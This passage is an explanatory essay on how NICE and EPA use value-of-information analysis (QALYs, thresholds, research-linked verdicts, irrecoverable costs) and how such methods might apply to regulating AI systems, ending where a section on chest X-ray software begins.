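# Applying health technology assessment's value-of-information methods to AI risk regulation

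## How drug appraisal chooses between adopting a treatment and researching it

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the appraisal of a treatment's benefits, harms and costs to decide whether a health system should adopt it. In England, this is done by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body whose committees judge new medicines and devices for the National Health Service (NHS). Such bodies usually have to decide soon after a product reaches the market, when there is the least evidence about it. They can act on that evidence or wait for more, which leaves patients without the treatment in the meantime. Value-of-information analysis, which health economists borrowed from decision theory, quantifies this choice by estimating how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the people making it knew more. Governments and companies face a similar choice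 when they decide whether to release, restrict or delay an AI system whose benefits and harms they cannot yet measure well.

### Licensing and appraisal

A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), licenses a product for sale if it judges that the product works and is safe enough. An appraisal body then considers whether the health system should adopt the product, given what else the same money could do for patients.

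A drug can get a licence and still fail appraisal. Lenacapavir is a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. The UK's medicines regulator approved it as safe and effective in December 2025. In September 2026, NICE declined to recommend it for the NHS in England, with a further decision due that November. Collins (2026), in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, criticised the refusal and attributed it to price. The trials had shown close to complete protection, but on NICE's modelling the manufacturer's price was too high for the health gained.

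When NICE recommends a treatment, NHS bodies are normally legally required to fund it within three months, under the rules in NICE's manual (NICE 2022, last updated March 2026). NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year.

### Counting health gained and health lost

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is one year of life in full health. To calculate the QALYs a treatment brings, analysts divide a patient's remaining life into states of health, give each state a weight on a scale where full health scores 1 and death scores 0, and multiply each weight by the time the patient spends in that state. Four years at a weight of 0.5, for example, come to two QALYs. Patients describe their own health, usually through a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, but the weights come from the wider public. Researchers ask a representative sample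 of the UK population to choose between states of health, and infer from the choices how bad people think each state is.

Measuring benefits in QALYs lets a committee compare a cancer drug with a hearing implant, but it requires some strong assumptions. One is that a QALY is worth the same whoever receives it. NICE starts from that assumption but makes an exception for severe disease, where a committee may multiply the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7.

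An appraisal has to count the health lost as well as the health gained. The NHS has a fixed budget, so the money it spends on a new drug is taken from other patients, most of whom nobody will ever identify. The cost-effectiveness threshold expresses this loss as an amount of money per QALY. NICE now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The conference paper *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* dates the change to 1 April 2026. Treatments for very rare diseases have a much higher limit, starting at £100,000.

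With a threshold in hand, analysts can state costs and benefits in the same unit. The net health effect of a technology is the health it gains minus the health lost elsewhere because of its cost:

net health effect = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

Suppose a drug gains a patient one QALY and costs an extra £30,000. At £25,000 per QALY, that money would have bought 1.2 QALYs elsewhere in the service, for a net loss of 0.2. At £35,000 it would have bought about 0.86, for a net gain of 0.14. The verdict on the drug can therefore depend on the threshold alone, and NICE asks for results at both ends of the range. Its committees have discretion within that range. Above £25,000 they consider how certain the estimate is, benefits not captured by the QALY, and health inequalities, and above £35,000 they need an increasingly strong case.

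In principle, the threshold is a fact about the NHS, the cost of a QALY in the programmes that a new drug displaces. NICE concedes that it lacks full information on the costs and benefits of those programmes, which is one reason it uses a range. Ministers decided the latest rise, and the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* set out a limited power for them to direct the figure. NICE expects the new range to let it approve three to five more medicines a year. If the official threshold is higher than the true cost of a QALY elsewhere in the NHS, buying a drug can reduce patients' health overall even when its calculated net health effect is positive. Part of the calculation therefore rests on a political decision, even in medicine, where the common unit is most developed.

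### What better evidence is worth

Every input to such a calculation is uncertain, including how well the drug works, how long its effect lasts, and what its side effects cost to treat. Analysts give each input a probability distribution, draw a value from each distribution, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. Each run represents one possible state of the world and produces a net health effect for every option.

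A decision-maker who cares only about the average result should pick the option with the highest average across the runs, however uncertain the results are. Uncertainty matters for a separate decision, whether to pay for more evidence, because the option with the highest average is the wrong one in some runs, and better evidence might reveal this in time. Karl Claxton in 1999 and David Meltzer in 2001 worked out how to apply this reasoning to medical research, according to *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), the first of two guides from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics.

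The value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding. The second guide, by Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, gives the definition. Write d for a decision, θ for the unknown facts, U(d, θ) for the net effect of that decision if those are the facts, and E for the average over everything the facts might be. Then:

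value of perfect information = E[max over d of U(d, θ)] − max over d of E[U(d, θ)]

Both terms involve choosing the best option and averaging over the possible facts, but in opposite order. In the first, the decision-maker learns the facts before choosing, and the term averages the results of those choices. In the second, the decision-maker has to choose one option for all cases based on its average result. The first term is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal when the same option is best whatever the facts.

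Fenwick and colleagues work through an example with three treatments, X, Y and Z, and five equally likely states of the world. Treatment Y has the highest average, at 13 QALYs, but is the best choice in only two of the five states. Someone who knew the true state before choosing would average 15 QALYs, so perfect information is worth 2 QALYs per patient.

Those 2 QALYs are the value per patient, so analysts multiply them by the number of people the answer will affect. With 100 patients a year for five years, and future health discounted, the example comes to 943 QALYs, or $47 million at $50,000 per QALY. The same uncertainty can therefore justify a large trial for a common disease and no trial for a rare one. One weakness of this method is that someone must estimate how many years the decision will stay relevant before a new drug or a price cut makes it obsolete. Fenwick and colleagues observe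 that published studies tend to use either one year or ten to twenty, with no clear justification, and that results can be highly sensitive to the choice.

No real study delivers perfect information, so the figure serves as a ceiling. If research would cost more than $47 million in this example, nobody should do it. If it would cost less, it may be worth doing, and the next step is to look at particular studies. The value of sample information is the expected gain from one particular study, with its own size, design and length of follow-up. Rothery and colleagues write X for the data that the study will produce:

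value of sample information = E over X of [max over d of E[U(d, θ) given X]] − max over d of E[U(d, θ)]

Here the decision-maker sees the data, revises the odds, and picks the option that is then best. If every plausible result would lead to the same choice, the study has no value for the decision. Resolving even large uncertainty about a quantity has no value if that quantity cannot change the choice. Analysts then subtract the study's cost from its value, along with the health that participants lose if they receive the inferior treatment during the study.

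The results depend on how well analysts describe the uncertainty. When they leave out a parameter because they have no data on it, they in effect treat it as known exactly. Fenwick and colleagues recommend giving it a wide distribution instead, based on expert judgement if necessary. Errors in the model's structure are harder to quantify, and Rothery and colleagues note that analysts often ignore them, which amounts to assuming that the model is perfect. The standard formulas also assume that the decision-maker is risk-neutral and would not give up some average health to avoid a small chance of disaster.

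Health systems have taken up the method unevenly. Fenwick and colleagues describe its use in real decisions as limited, partly because people find it complex and hard to interpret. The Netherlands goes further than most. According to *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure*, a cost-effectiveness study, Dutch guidelines require an estimate of the value of perfect information whenever a treatment's cost-effectiveness is in any doubt. The study scaled its own estimate to the eligible population over five years, from 53,140 patients in 2020 to 61,019 in 2024.

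### Four verdicts and seven questions

Even when research is worth its cost, an appraisal body must still decide whether to allow the treatment while the research goes on. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies*, distinguish four verdicts. The body can approve a technology for general use or reject it. The two verdicts in between are "approval with research", which allows general use during a study, and "only in research", which limits use to people in a suitable study.

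Approving a treatment can prevent further research on it. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) give two reasons in *Informing a decision framework*, the report to the NHS's research programme that the later paper grew from. Once the health service funds a treatment, its manufacturer has little incentive to run another trial. Doctors are also unlikely to think it ethical to randomly assign patients to go without a treatment that the health service has just endorsed. Early approval then benefits today's patients but disadvantages future ones, who will live with any mistake that further trials can no longer reveal.

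Claxton and colleagues reduce the decision to seven questions, which a committee takes in order:

1. Is the technology cost-effective on current expectations, meaning that its average net health effect is positive?
2. Would approval commit significant costs that nobody could recover if the approval were later withdrawn?
3. Does more research look worthwhile, given how likely a mistake is and how much health it would cost?
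4. Can researchers carry out the necessary study once the technology is in general use, or, for a technology that looks like a net loss, without general use?
5. Will other uncertainties resolve themselves with time, for instance through a price cut, a rival product or somebody else's trial?
6. Taking all of this into account, are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
7. Are the benefits of approving now greater than what approval gives up?

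The committee can approve a drug early in the process if its benefits are large and well documented and its price is modest, because little uncertainty remains. If there is more to learn and no significant irrecoverable cost, the decision depends mostly on whether the research can still be done once the drug is approved. If it can, and the research is worth its cost, a drug with a positive expected effect should get "approval with research". If approval would prevent the study, the committee has to compare the health that current patients would gain from immediate access with the health that future patients would gain from the study's findings. It should choose "only in research" only if future patients would gain more.

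A negative expected effect rules out only approval without further research. If a trial might overturn the estimate and can go ahead without general use, as most trials can, the natural verdict is "only in research". But some things, such as rare side effects, long-term outcomes and the improvements clinicians make with practice, come to light only in wide use. Claxton and colleagues accept that a body might then approve, with research, a technology it expects to do net harm, provided that the value of what it learns exceeds the harm done in learning it.

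A lower price increases a drug's net health effect, which increases the health lost by waiting and usually reduces the value of further evidence, so a discount can change the verdict from "only in research" to approval. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, point out that the price at which approval becomes the better verdict is always lower than the price at which the drug breaks even on average. A manufacturer can accept the restriction, cut its price, or do the research before launch. But if the doubt concerns serious harm, even a free drug can warrant rejection or restriction to a study.

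NICE uses versions of the two intermediate verdicts. If it recommends a treatment for research only, the NHS has no duty to pay for it. For medicines, NICE also offers "managed access", in which patients receive a drug for up to five years while the manufacturer and the NHS collect data. A dedicated fund pays for the drug at a temporary price. This resembles approval with research, though NICE reserves it for drugs that it does not yet recommend but plausibly could.

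The arrangement also addresses a problem that Claxton and colleagues identified in 2012. NICE could then ask for research as a condition of approval but could not credibly enforce the request, because withdrawing a useful drug from patients to punish a company for a missing study seemed unethical. Under the terms of managed access, new patients cannot start the drug if the data are disappointing, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if the company breaks the data agreement and the breach cannot be repaired.

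### Costs that approval cannot take back

An irrecoverable cost is a loss that results from approving a treatment and that withdrawing approval later can't undo. Equipment is the clearest example. A hospital buys a machine expected to last ten years, and analysts spread its price over all the patients it will treat in that time. If the appraisal body withdraws approval in the third year, the hospital has already paid the share of the price assigned to patients the machine will no longer treat.

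Claxton and colleagues add a less obvious case that involves no equipment. Many treatments cost more at the start than they return in immediate health, and make up the difference only through years of better health or lower spending. If a patient starts such a treatment shortly before unfavourable evidence arrives, the early loss may never be recovered. Whether this should affect the decision depends on whether patients can wait. Patients with a chronic illness can often start next year, when more is known, but an acute illness requires a decision today.

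Costs of this kind can justify holding back a technology even when its expected effect is positive and research could continue alongside general use. They matter only if something, such as a trial result or a new competitor, might later change the verdict. If nothing could, the machine will be used for its full ten years, and the way its cost was spread makes no difference. If something could, there is value in keeping the choice open until more is known, which is called the option value of delay. This idea rests on a general economic theory of irreversible choice. Economists have applied the full list of questions to real products, including a heart device. Claxton and colleagues even allow a technology that looks cost-effective to be rejected outright when no study is worth doing but the uncertainty will resolve on its own with time.

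Waiting for more research before adopting a treatment disadvantages identifiable people. Fenwick and colleagues note that patients outside the study go without what may well be the best treatment available.

### A ten-year example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations combine. Suppose a new treatment has a 60% chance of gaining 1,000 QALYs a year across the population, net of its cost, and a 40% chance of losing 1,000 a year. The decision matters for ten years. A free study will establish which is true after two years, and it can run whether or not the treatment is in general use. The example ignores discounting and the few patients in the study.

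The treatment gains an average of 200 QALYs a year (600 minus 400), so approving it for the full ten years yields 2,000. Approval with research yields the same 200 a year for the first two years, or 400. The health system then keeps the treatment only if it works, which gives a 60% chance of 1,000 QALYs a year for eight years, or 4,800 on average. The total is 5,200. An "only in research" decision forgoes the first 400, so it yields 4,800.

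The table's last column adds an irrecoverable cost equivalent to 1,500 QALYs, which the health system pays in full on the day it approves the treatment for general use.

| Verdict | Years 1–2 | Years 3–10 | Total QALYs | Total with an irrecoverable cost of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Approval with research | 400 | 4,800 | 5,200 | 3,700 |
| Only in research | 0 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 3,900 |
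| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approval with research is the best option without the irrecoverable cost, but including that cost makes "only in research" better, even though approving the treatment outright would still gain an expected 500 QALYs. Approval with research incurs the cost for certain. "Only in research" incurs it only if the study turns out well, which happens 60% of the time, so it avoids 40% of the cost on average. However, it forgoes 400 QALYs in the first two years. The two options are equally good when the irrecoverable cost is 1,000 QALYs, because 40% of that is 400. Above 1,000 QALYs, "only in research" is better.

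The same figures give the value of information. Someone who knew from the first day whether the treatment worked would use it for ten years if it did and never if it did not, gaining an average of 6,000 QALYs. Perfect information is therefore worth 4,000 QALYs, the difference from plain approval. The two-year study, run alongside general use, is worth 3,200 QALYs, which is 800 less because the answer comes two years late.

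A less accurate study would be worth much less. If it gave the right answer only 80% of the time, approval with research would yield 3,600 QALYs and the study would be worth 1,600. At 60% accuracy it would be worth nothing, because an unfavourable result would only bring the odds down to even. The health system would still have no reason to drop the treatment, so it would do the same thing whatever the study found.

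The example also assumes that a health system stops using a treatment once a study has found it harmful. Fenwick and colleagues warn that practices of this sort are difficult to eliminate after adoption. Suppose there is some chance that doctors keep using the treatment after a finding of harm, which would lose 1,000 QALYs a year for eight years. Even with no irrecoverable cost, approval with research loses its lead of 400 QALYs over only in research once that chance exceeds one in eight (40% × one in eight × 8,000 = 400). If approval made the study impossible, plain approval would yield 2,000 QALYs and only in research 4,800. Waiting would remain the better choice unless the study took longer than about six years and eight months.

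This arithmetic is not specific to medicine. Rothery and colleagues deliberately leave the measure of payoff open so that people in other fields can supply their own. But to use the method, somebody has to name the options, agree on a unit, put probabilities on the outcomes, find a study that could change the decision, and have the power to act on the results. Which of these steps can anyone carry out for an AI system?

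## A heart device and a chemical test judged by the value of further evidence

Researchers have carried out nearly all of these steps for two products outside AI. Health economists applied all seven questions to a heart device, and a US regulator used the same kind of calculation to assess a laboratory test for toxic chemicals. The US regulator's position is closer to an AI regulator's, because it has to control risks from products already in use and usually has no human trials to rely on.

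### A heart device with one year of evidence

Enhanced external counterpulsation treats chronic angina, the chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle. A machine inflates cuffs around the patient's legs in time with the heartbeat to push blood back towards the heart. Claxton and colleagues made it one of four case studies in their 2012 report to the NHS's research programme. NICE never appraised the device, so the conclusions about it are the researchers' own.

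The evidence came from one randomised trial, which compared the treatment with an inactive version and followed patients for 12 months. Patients' quality of life improved by about 0.07 on a scale where 1 is full health. Nobody knew how long the improvement would last, which mattered because most of the cost falls at the start.

To fill the gap, the researchers asked five experts experienced with the device to estimate the chance that a patient who was still benefiting would continue to benefit for another year. Each expert worked alone and spread their answer over a chart of possible values, which recorded their uncertainty as well as their best guess. The researchers then combined the five charts with equal weight. The average estimate was 76% for the second year, 74% for the third and 72% for each year after that. At these rates, about 40% of surviving patients would still benefit in the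 fourth year.

The treatment is only just cost-effective. It costs £4,744 per patient over a lifetime and gains 0.245 QALYs, or £19,391 per QALY, when NICE's threshold range started at £20,000. At that threshold, the net health effect is 0.0074 QALYs per patient, which is less than three days of full health. About 109,800 people could have the treatment straight away and another 9,500 would become eligible each year, so the net health effect over ten years totals 1,405 QALYs. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, the total would be 16,334.

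*Are there significant irrecoverable costs?* There are two kinds. The first is equipment, which makes up £170 million (19%) of the £896 million total. Each machine costs £90,000 and lasts ten years. The second is the health displaced elsewhere in the NHS, which a patient's treatment does not make up for until the 14th year. For the whole population, the break-even point comes in the 17th year. Angina is a chronic condition, so the NHS can put off both kinds of cost.

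The heart device had only a 43% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY, but its average effect was positive because the gains when it worked well were larger than the losses when it did not. The published figures imply an average gain of about 25,000 QALYs in the good cases and an average loss of about 16,000 in the bad ones. Perfect information was worth 9,287 QALYs, more than six times the expected gain from approving the device. The researchers considered trials costing between £1.5 million and £10 million, equivalent to 75 to 500 QALYs, so a trial could be worth its cost even if it provided only a small part of the value of perfect information.

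They then calculated the value of resolving each unknown separately. Perfect information on the size of the first-year improvement was worth 8,511 QALYs, even though the trial had already measured it. For how long the benefit lasts, the value was 2,709 QALYs, although the only evidence was expert opinion. In the model, patients who keep benefiting keep their first-year improvement, so an error in that number affects every later year. A small error could also change the decision, because the device stopped being cost-effective if the true improvement was 0.0685 instead of 0.0717, a difference of about 4%. Learning how many patients would need repeat sessions was worth nothing, since it could not change the decision.

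The research probably could not go ahead after approval. A better estimate of the improvement would require another randomised trial, and the researchers doubted that anyone could run one once the device was in widespread use. They calculated the results twice, once assuming that research would be possible after approval and once assuming that it would not.

To judge whether other uncertainties would resolve with time, the researchers looked for expected price cuts, rival products and other trials, and found none. They also tested a scenario in which a new treatment made the device obsolete after five years. In that case, a trial with one year of follow-up would still have been worth its cost if it reported within four years.

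The benefits of research are greater than its costs, but delay reduces them sharply. If the device were already in general use, research that reported immediately would be worth up to 9,287 QALYs, and research that reported a year later up to 3,435. The value falls because most of the patients in the ten-year total already have angina on the day of approval, and clinics would treat them before the results arrived. Speed therefore mattered more than thoroughness. A trial that followed patients for one year and reported promptly could be worth up to 3,238 QALYs, while one that followed them for four years could be worth at most 2,170.

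*Are the benefits of approving now greater than what is lost by doing so?* The table gives the expected gain from each option compared with rejecting the device, at £20,000 per QALY and before subtracting the cost of the research.

| Option | QALYs gained if the research reports after 3 years | QALYs gained if it reports after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Approval with research | 3,982 | 2,434 |
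| Only in research | 7,596 | 4,012 |
| Truth known from the start | 10,692 | 10,692 |

The verdict was "only in research". This was better than approval with research as long as the results arrived within nine years, even assuming a trial could run alongside general use. The figures assume a trial with four years of follow-up, which could not produce results within three years, but a one-year trial would have provided about 94% of the information.

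The larger risk was that nobody would run the trial. Restricting use to research amounts to rejection if the research never happens, and patients then lose the 1,405 QALYs that approval was expected to bring. On the three-year figures, "only in research" remains better than plain approval if the trial has more than roughly a one-in-five chance of being completed.

### What the experts' estimates changed

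Analysts who lack long-term data often present a few fixed scenarios instead of asking experts for probabilities. Claxton and colleagues also ran such scenarios. They found that using the device would lose about 29,900 QALYs if the benefit lasted only one year and about 10,900 if it lasted four years, but would gain about 119,200 if it lasted for life.

Presented this way, research looks much less valuable than it is. If the benefit is assumed to last one year, the device is almost certainly a bad buy, so perfect information about everything else is worth 1.4 QALYs. If the benefit is assumed to be lifelong, the device is almost certainly a good buy, and the information is worth 394 QALYs. For a four-year benefit, the value is 3,228. Weighting these three values by the probabilities implied by the experts' answers gives an average of 1,442, but this leaves out the main uncertainty, which is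 about which scenario is true. When the researchers included it, the value of perfect information rose to between 13,000 and 14,200 QALYs, depending on the calculation. The main analysis used the experts' full answers, which allowed for every duration in between, and produced a value of 9,287.

Asking the experts therefore turned three incompatible answers into one decision and showed how much a trial could be worth, but it did not strengthen the long-term evidence. The case for a treatment that breaks even in its 14th year depends heavily on what five people believed about a period no trial had covered. If they were overconfident, their estimates were too narrow, and the calculation would also tend to understate the value of studying how long the benefit lasts. People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe lack even the experience these experts had with their own patients.

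### How NICE has used research-linked verdicts

Claxton and colleagues reviewed all of NICE's draft and final guidance up to January 2010 and concluded that the two intermediate verdicts applied more widely than NICE had used them. Their other three case studies were drug appraisals in which NICE called for more evidence. In each one, NICE put the request in a separate research section and then approved or rejected the drugs in the usual way.

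These decisions do not appear to have been based on formal value-of-information figures. NICE's appraisals already included the simulations that such figures require, but calculating the value of resolving each uncertainty took extra analysis, and appraisals did not commonly gather information on future prices, rival products or trials in progress. In 2004, for instance, NICE approved the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel for up to 12 months after certain heart attacks and episodes of unstable angina, and asked for research on the best length of treatment. Five years later, in 2009, researchers published an analysis of what that research would be worth.

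The calculation supported approving clopidogrel. The drug had about a 52% chance of being the best option at 12 months, and perfect information was worth 5,194 QALYs. But patients with an acute illness can't wait for a trial, and restricting the drug to research would have been better only if the results had arrived within three years. Omalizumab, an asthma drug that NICE rejected for children aged 6 to 11, cost £93,844 per QALY, and in the simulations it had no chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 or £30,000 per QALY. Further research therefore had no value for the decision at that price, although NICE had recommended a trial.

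### A fast chemical test and a slow one

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is responsible for thousands of chemicals that people come into contact with even though nobody has studied their effects closely. About 42,000 chemicals are in active commercial use in the United States. Laboratories have tested repeated doses in animals for about 15% of them, and federal agencies have published human health assessments for 1.8%.

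In the traditional test, a laboratory gives a chemical to rats or mice for up to two years and examines their organs for disease. EPA assumes that the whole study takes four years and costs $4 million, and that its staff then need another four years to use the results to estimate a daily dose unlikely to harm people.

EPA's alternative is the Transcriptomic Assessment Product, or ETAP. Rats receive the chemical for five days, and researchers measure gene activity in 12 tissues to find the lowest dose at which related groups of genes respond. The method does not identify which disease, if any, the chemical might cause. It produces the same kind of daily dose as the traditional method does, but with more uncertainty. It takes about six months and costs about $200,000.

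In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) developed the method for judging whether the more precise answer is worth waiting another seven and a half years. EPA applied it in its *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023). The figures below come from that peer-review draft. The final version, *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024), reached the same overall conclusion.

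The analysts first had to describe what anyone knows about a chemical before testing it. They took 608 chemicals that government agencies had already evaluated and treated an untested one as if it were another member of the group. Leaving out a few extreme cases, the doses at which these chemicals cause harm span about six orders of magnitude, so the most potent is roughly a million times as toxic as the least. On a scale of powers of ten, this gives a standard deviation of 0.912. A test then narrows the range according to the standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates. If s is the standard deviation before the test and t is the test's own error:

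standard deviation after the test = √(s²t² ÷ (s² + t²))

The five-day test, with an error of 0.442, reduces the standard deviation to 0.398. The two-year study, with an error of 0.334, reduces it to 0.313. Before any test, the analysts could be 95% confident of a chemical's potency only to within a factor of about 60 in either direction. The short test reduces that to a factor of about 6 and the long study to about 4, so most of the gain in knowledge is available within six months.

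### Putting a price on the wait

EPA measured both the harm from a chemical and the cost of reducing exposure in dollars. To value the harm, it multiplied the share of people whom the chemical would harm by the number exposed and by an annual cost per person harmed. The main analysis used $10,000 a year, informed by published costs of chronic conditions, and other runs used $1,000 and $110,000. The highest figure represents a death and is the $8.8 million that EPA assigns to a statistical life, spread over 80 years. Reducing exposure cost up to $23.1 billion a year in the main analysis. The analysts added up both amounts over 20 years, discounted future amounts at 5% a year, and allowed two years for any new rule to take effect.

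Health losses accumulate until a rule is in force. Suppose a chemical harms one in every thousand Americans, or 330,000 people. At $10,000 each, the harm comes to $3.3 billion a year. If a rule would eliminate that harm, waiting another seven and a half years for the long study costs about $25 billion before discounting, compared with $3.8 million in extra laboratory costs.

While researchers study a chemical already on the market, people stay exposed to it and suffer any harm it causes. In drug appraisal, by contrast, most patients go without a new drug during the research. Waiting for evidence on an AI system resembles the chemical case if the public already uses the system, and the drug case if its developer has not yet released it.

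EPA ran the calculation for two kinds of regulator. One weighs costs against benefits and chooses the reduction in exposure with the lowest expected total cost. The other ignores the cost of controls and acts when it is confident that the average risk exceeds a fixed target, set at one in a million in the main analysis. If the target falls within the range of uncertainty about that risk, the second regulator waits for more evidence.

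EPA found that the short test was usually more valuable than the long study across 306 scenarios, which varied exposure, severity of harm, the cost of controls and other inputs. For the regulator that weighs costs and benefits, 81% of scenarios favoured the short test and 19% favoured neither. For the regulator with a fixed target, 9% of scenarios required no test, and the short test was more valuable in 89% to 99% of the rest, depending on the measure of value. Over 20 years, the short test's median advantage over the long study was $47 billion for the first regulator and $81 billion for the second.

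The long study often had a negative net value for the regulator that weighs costs and benefits. Free and immediate information can never make a decision worse on average, but this study's results would arrive only after eight years. The regulator could instead set a limit at once, based on evidence from the 608 earlier chemicals, and the harm done during the wait often exceeded the benefit of a more accurate limit later.

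The dollar figures are less reliable than the direction of the result. The main analysis assumed that all 330 million Americans are exposed to the chemical, and the exposure model assumed that every product of the relevant type contains it. EPA acknowledges that the model probably overestimates real exposure. Larger exposures make delay more expensive, which favours the faster test. The analysts chose which combinations to include as scenarios, so 81% of scenarios does not mean an 81% probability. The estimate of the short test's precision within a single study came from 14 chemicals, while the long study's came from 584 datasets. On the other hand, the analysts set the staff cost of the long assessment at zero, which favoured the long study.

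The method also assigns no value to a test that only confirms the safety of a chemical the regulator would have left alone. EPA's analysts recognised that greater confidence in a chemical's safety has some value, but found no agreed way to measure it.

### Starting probabilities, a common unit and limited losses

The chemical study shows that a risk regulator can use value-of-information analysis without human trials. It used data on a large group of earlier products to form a prior, which is an estimate made before any evidence on the product itself. For such a prior to be sound, someone must have measured the earlier products on a common scale, and the new product must resemble them. Even for chemicals, the resemblance is uncertain. Agencies may have chosen to evaluate chemicals they already suspected of being toxic, in which case a typical untested chemical is safer than the prior implies.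 EPA could at least rerun its analysis with a different spread of toxicities.

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, fit these conditions poorly. There have been far fewer of them than chemicals, and nobody has measured their harms on a single scale. Developers also design each one to do things that earlier models could not, so past models may be least informative about the abilities that most worry regulators.

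The heart device study had no comparable group of products to draw on, so its prior came from one trial and five experts. This was enough partly because the experts only had to judge how long an improvement that doctors had already observed would last. Each study also needed a common unit, and its institution had settled on one long before. NICE had the QALY, and EPA had official guidance on putting a dollar value on illness and death.

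Both calculations also limited how bad the outcome could be. The model of the heart device assumed that treatment always helps at least a little in the first year, so at worst the NHS would spend £896 million for almost no benefit, a loss of about 45,000 QALYs at £20,000 each. The chemical study capped the annual cost per person and fixed the number of people. The analysts also left out the most potent substances, such as the dioxin TCDD, when they measured how widely toxicity varies. This is reasonable for choosing a test for a typical untested chemical, but it would remove the cases that matter most to a regulator concerned mainly with rare disasters.

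## AI tools used in the NHS while evidence is gathered

NICE already links recommendations on AI tools to further research. In 2022 it introduced early value assessment, a fast procedure for devices and software that might meet a pressing need but have too little evidence for a full appraisal. Many of these products use AI to read scans or help plan treatment. Each does a narrow task, and a trained professional normally checks the result, so they are easier to appraise than a general-purpose model.

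### How early value assessment works

NHS England and other interested groups propose topics, and a NICE board decides which to take forward. The products are typically low-risk. An outside academic team reviews the evidence and usually builds an economic model, and a NICE committee then gives a verdict on each product. The process takes about six months, according to *NICE's early value assessment* (2025) by Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, who work in one of the academic teams, at the University of Exeter.

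The committee can allow a product while the company gathers evidence, restrict it to research, or reject it. Allowing it in the meantime resembles "approval with research", except that hospitals have no duty to pay for the product.

A product allowed into use typically comes with an evidence generation plan, which lists the gaps in the evidence and suggests studies to fill them. These plans rely mostly on data from everyday use, with few new randomised trials. The company is responsible for collecting the data. NICE contacts the company within six months to confirm that agreements are in place, and then once a year to check progress. At the end of the period, usually three years, the company submits its evidence and NICE decides whether the NHS should adopt the product routinely.

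Slides in one set of NICE committee papers list what members should consider. For use with data collection, the criteria are whether there is enough evidence of potential benefit, whether the risks are acceptable, and whether the NHS can integrate the product. Significant uncertainty about risks or benefits points towards a research-only recommendation. The slides do not cover irrecoverable costs or whether the necessary study could still go ahead after approval, both of which are central to the method that Claxton and colleagues developed.

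NICE does not require value-of-information analysis at this stage either. Lovell and colleagues would like to see more of it, but point to a lack of time and expertise. The analysis also needs a working economic model. Of nine assessments that NICE published or updated in the year to September 2025, only four developed or adapted a full model. Two specified only what a model would contain.

Irrecoverable costs are a particular problem for software. A hospital has to train staff and connect the tool to its other systems, and it is unlikely to get that money back if it later drops the tool. Removing the tool can add to the cost. The Exeter team found no NICE guidance on how to estimate these costs.

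Most NICE assessments allow the use of at least one product. In *Learning While Using*, Wong and McArthur counted 12 assessments between June 2025 and June 2026, by which time NICE had renamed the results "early-use" guidance. NICE allowed 41 of the 89 technologies to be used while evidence was gathered, and only one assessment, of AI-assisted heart ultrasound, produced no positive recommendation.

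The choice between the two intermediate verdicts can be close. In a 2024 draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, NICE's committee wanted more research before the NHS used DERM, software that assesses skin lesions for signs of cancer. In the final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, the committee allowed the NHS to use DERM while the company gathered evidence.

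### Radiotherapy contouring, allowed during evidence gathering

Before radiotherapy, clinicians outline the tumour and nearby healthy organs on a scan so that the radiation reaches the tumour and largely spares the organs. This work, called contouring, takes a lot of their time. AI tools can draft the outlines for a professional to correct. In September 2023, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* allowed the use of nine such products for up to three years.

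Of the 79 studies available to the committee, 52 were conference abstracts, and the academic team extracted data from 15. Clinicians rated most of the AI outlines as ready to use or needing only minor edits, and the tools were consistently quicker than drawing by hand, even counting the time spent checking and correcting. They did worst on small structures such as the optic nerve and the cochlea, where some outlines were unusable. The committee concluded that AI contouring with professional review was probably as good as manual contouring, and faster.

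It asked for more evidence on how much editing the outlines need, how much staff time the tools save, and how often errors occur. It also asked how the tools affect the radiation dose that reaches the tumour and healthy organs, which matters more directly to patients than how closely an AI outline resembles a human one.

A break-even analysis suggests where further evidence could matter. The most expensive product cost £50 per treatment plan and would have to save about 47 minutes of a senior radiographer's time to break even. The cheapest cost £4 and would have to save 4 minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true saving is between 10 and 30 minutes. Anywhere in that range, the £4 tool would save money and the £50 tool would lose it, so a study of staff time could not change the decision about either on cost alone. It could change the decision about a £20 tool, which would break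 even at about 19 minutes.

Two conditions limit what the NHS could lose. A trained professional must review every outline before anyone uses it to plan treatment, which should catch most mistakes before they cause harm. NICE also advised hospitals to consider the three-year review when negotiating contract length, and a hospital with a short contract has less to lose if the verdict changes.

The three years ended in September 2026. That May, NICE still listed the contouring topic as *Awaiting development*, meaning it had not yet begun work on the guidance. Even an early assessment takes about six months, so a new verdict by September was unlikely. NICE's recommendations do not cover what hospitals should do if the period ends without one. In a 2026 abstract for the European radiotherapy congress ESTRO, researchers at Guy's Cancer in London described published evidence on how the tools affect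 NHS workflow as still limited. NICE had asked about time saved, among other things, in 2023.

### Chest X-ray software, restricted to research

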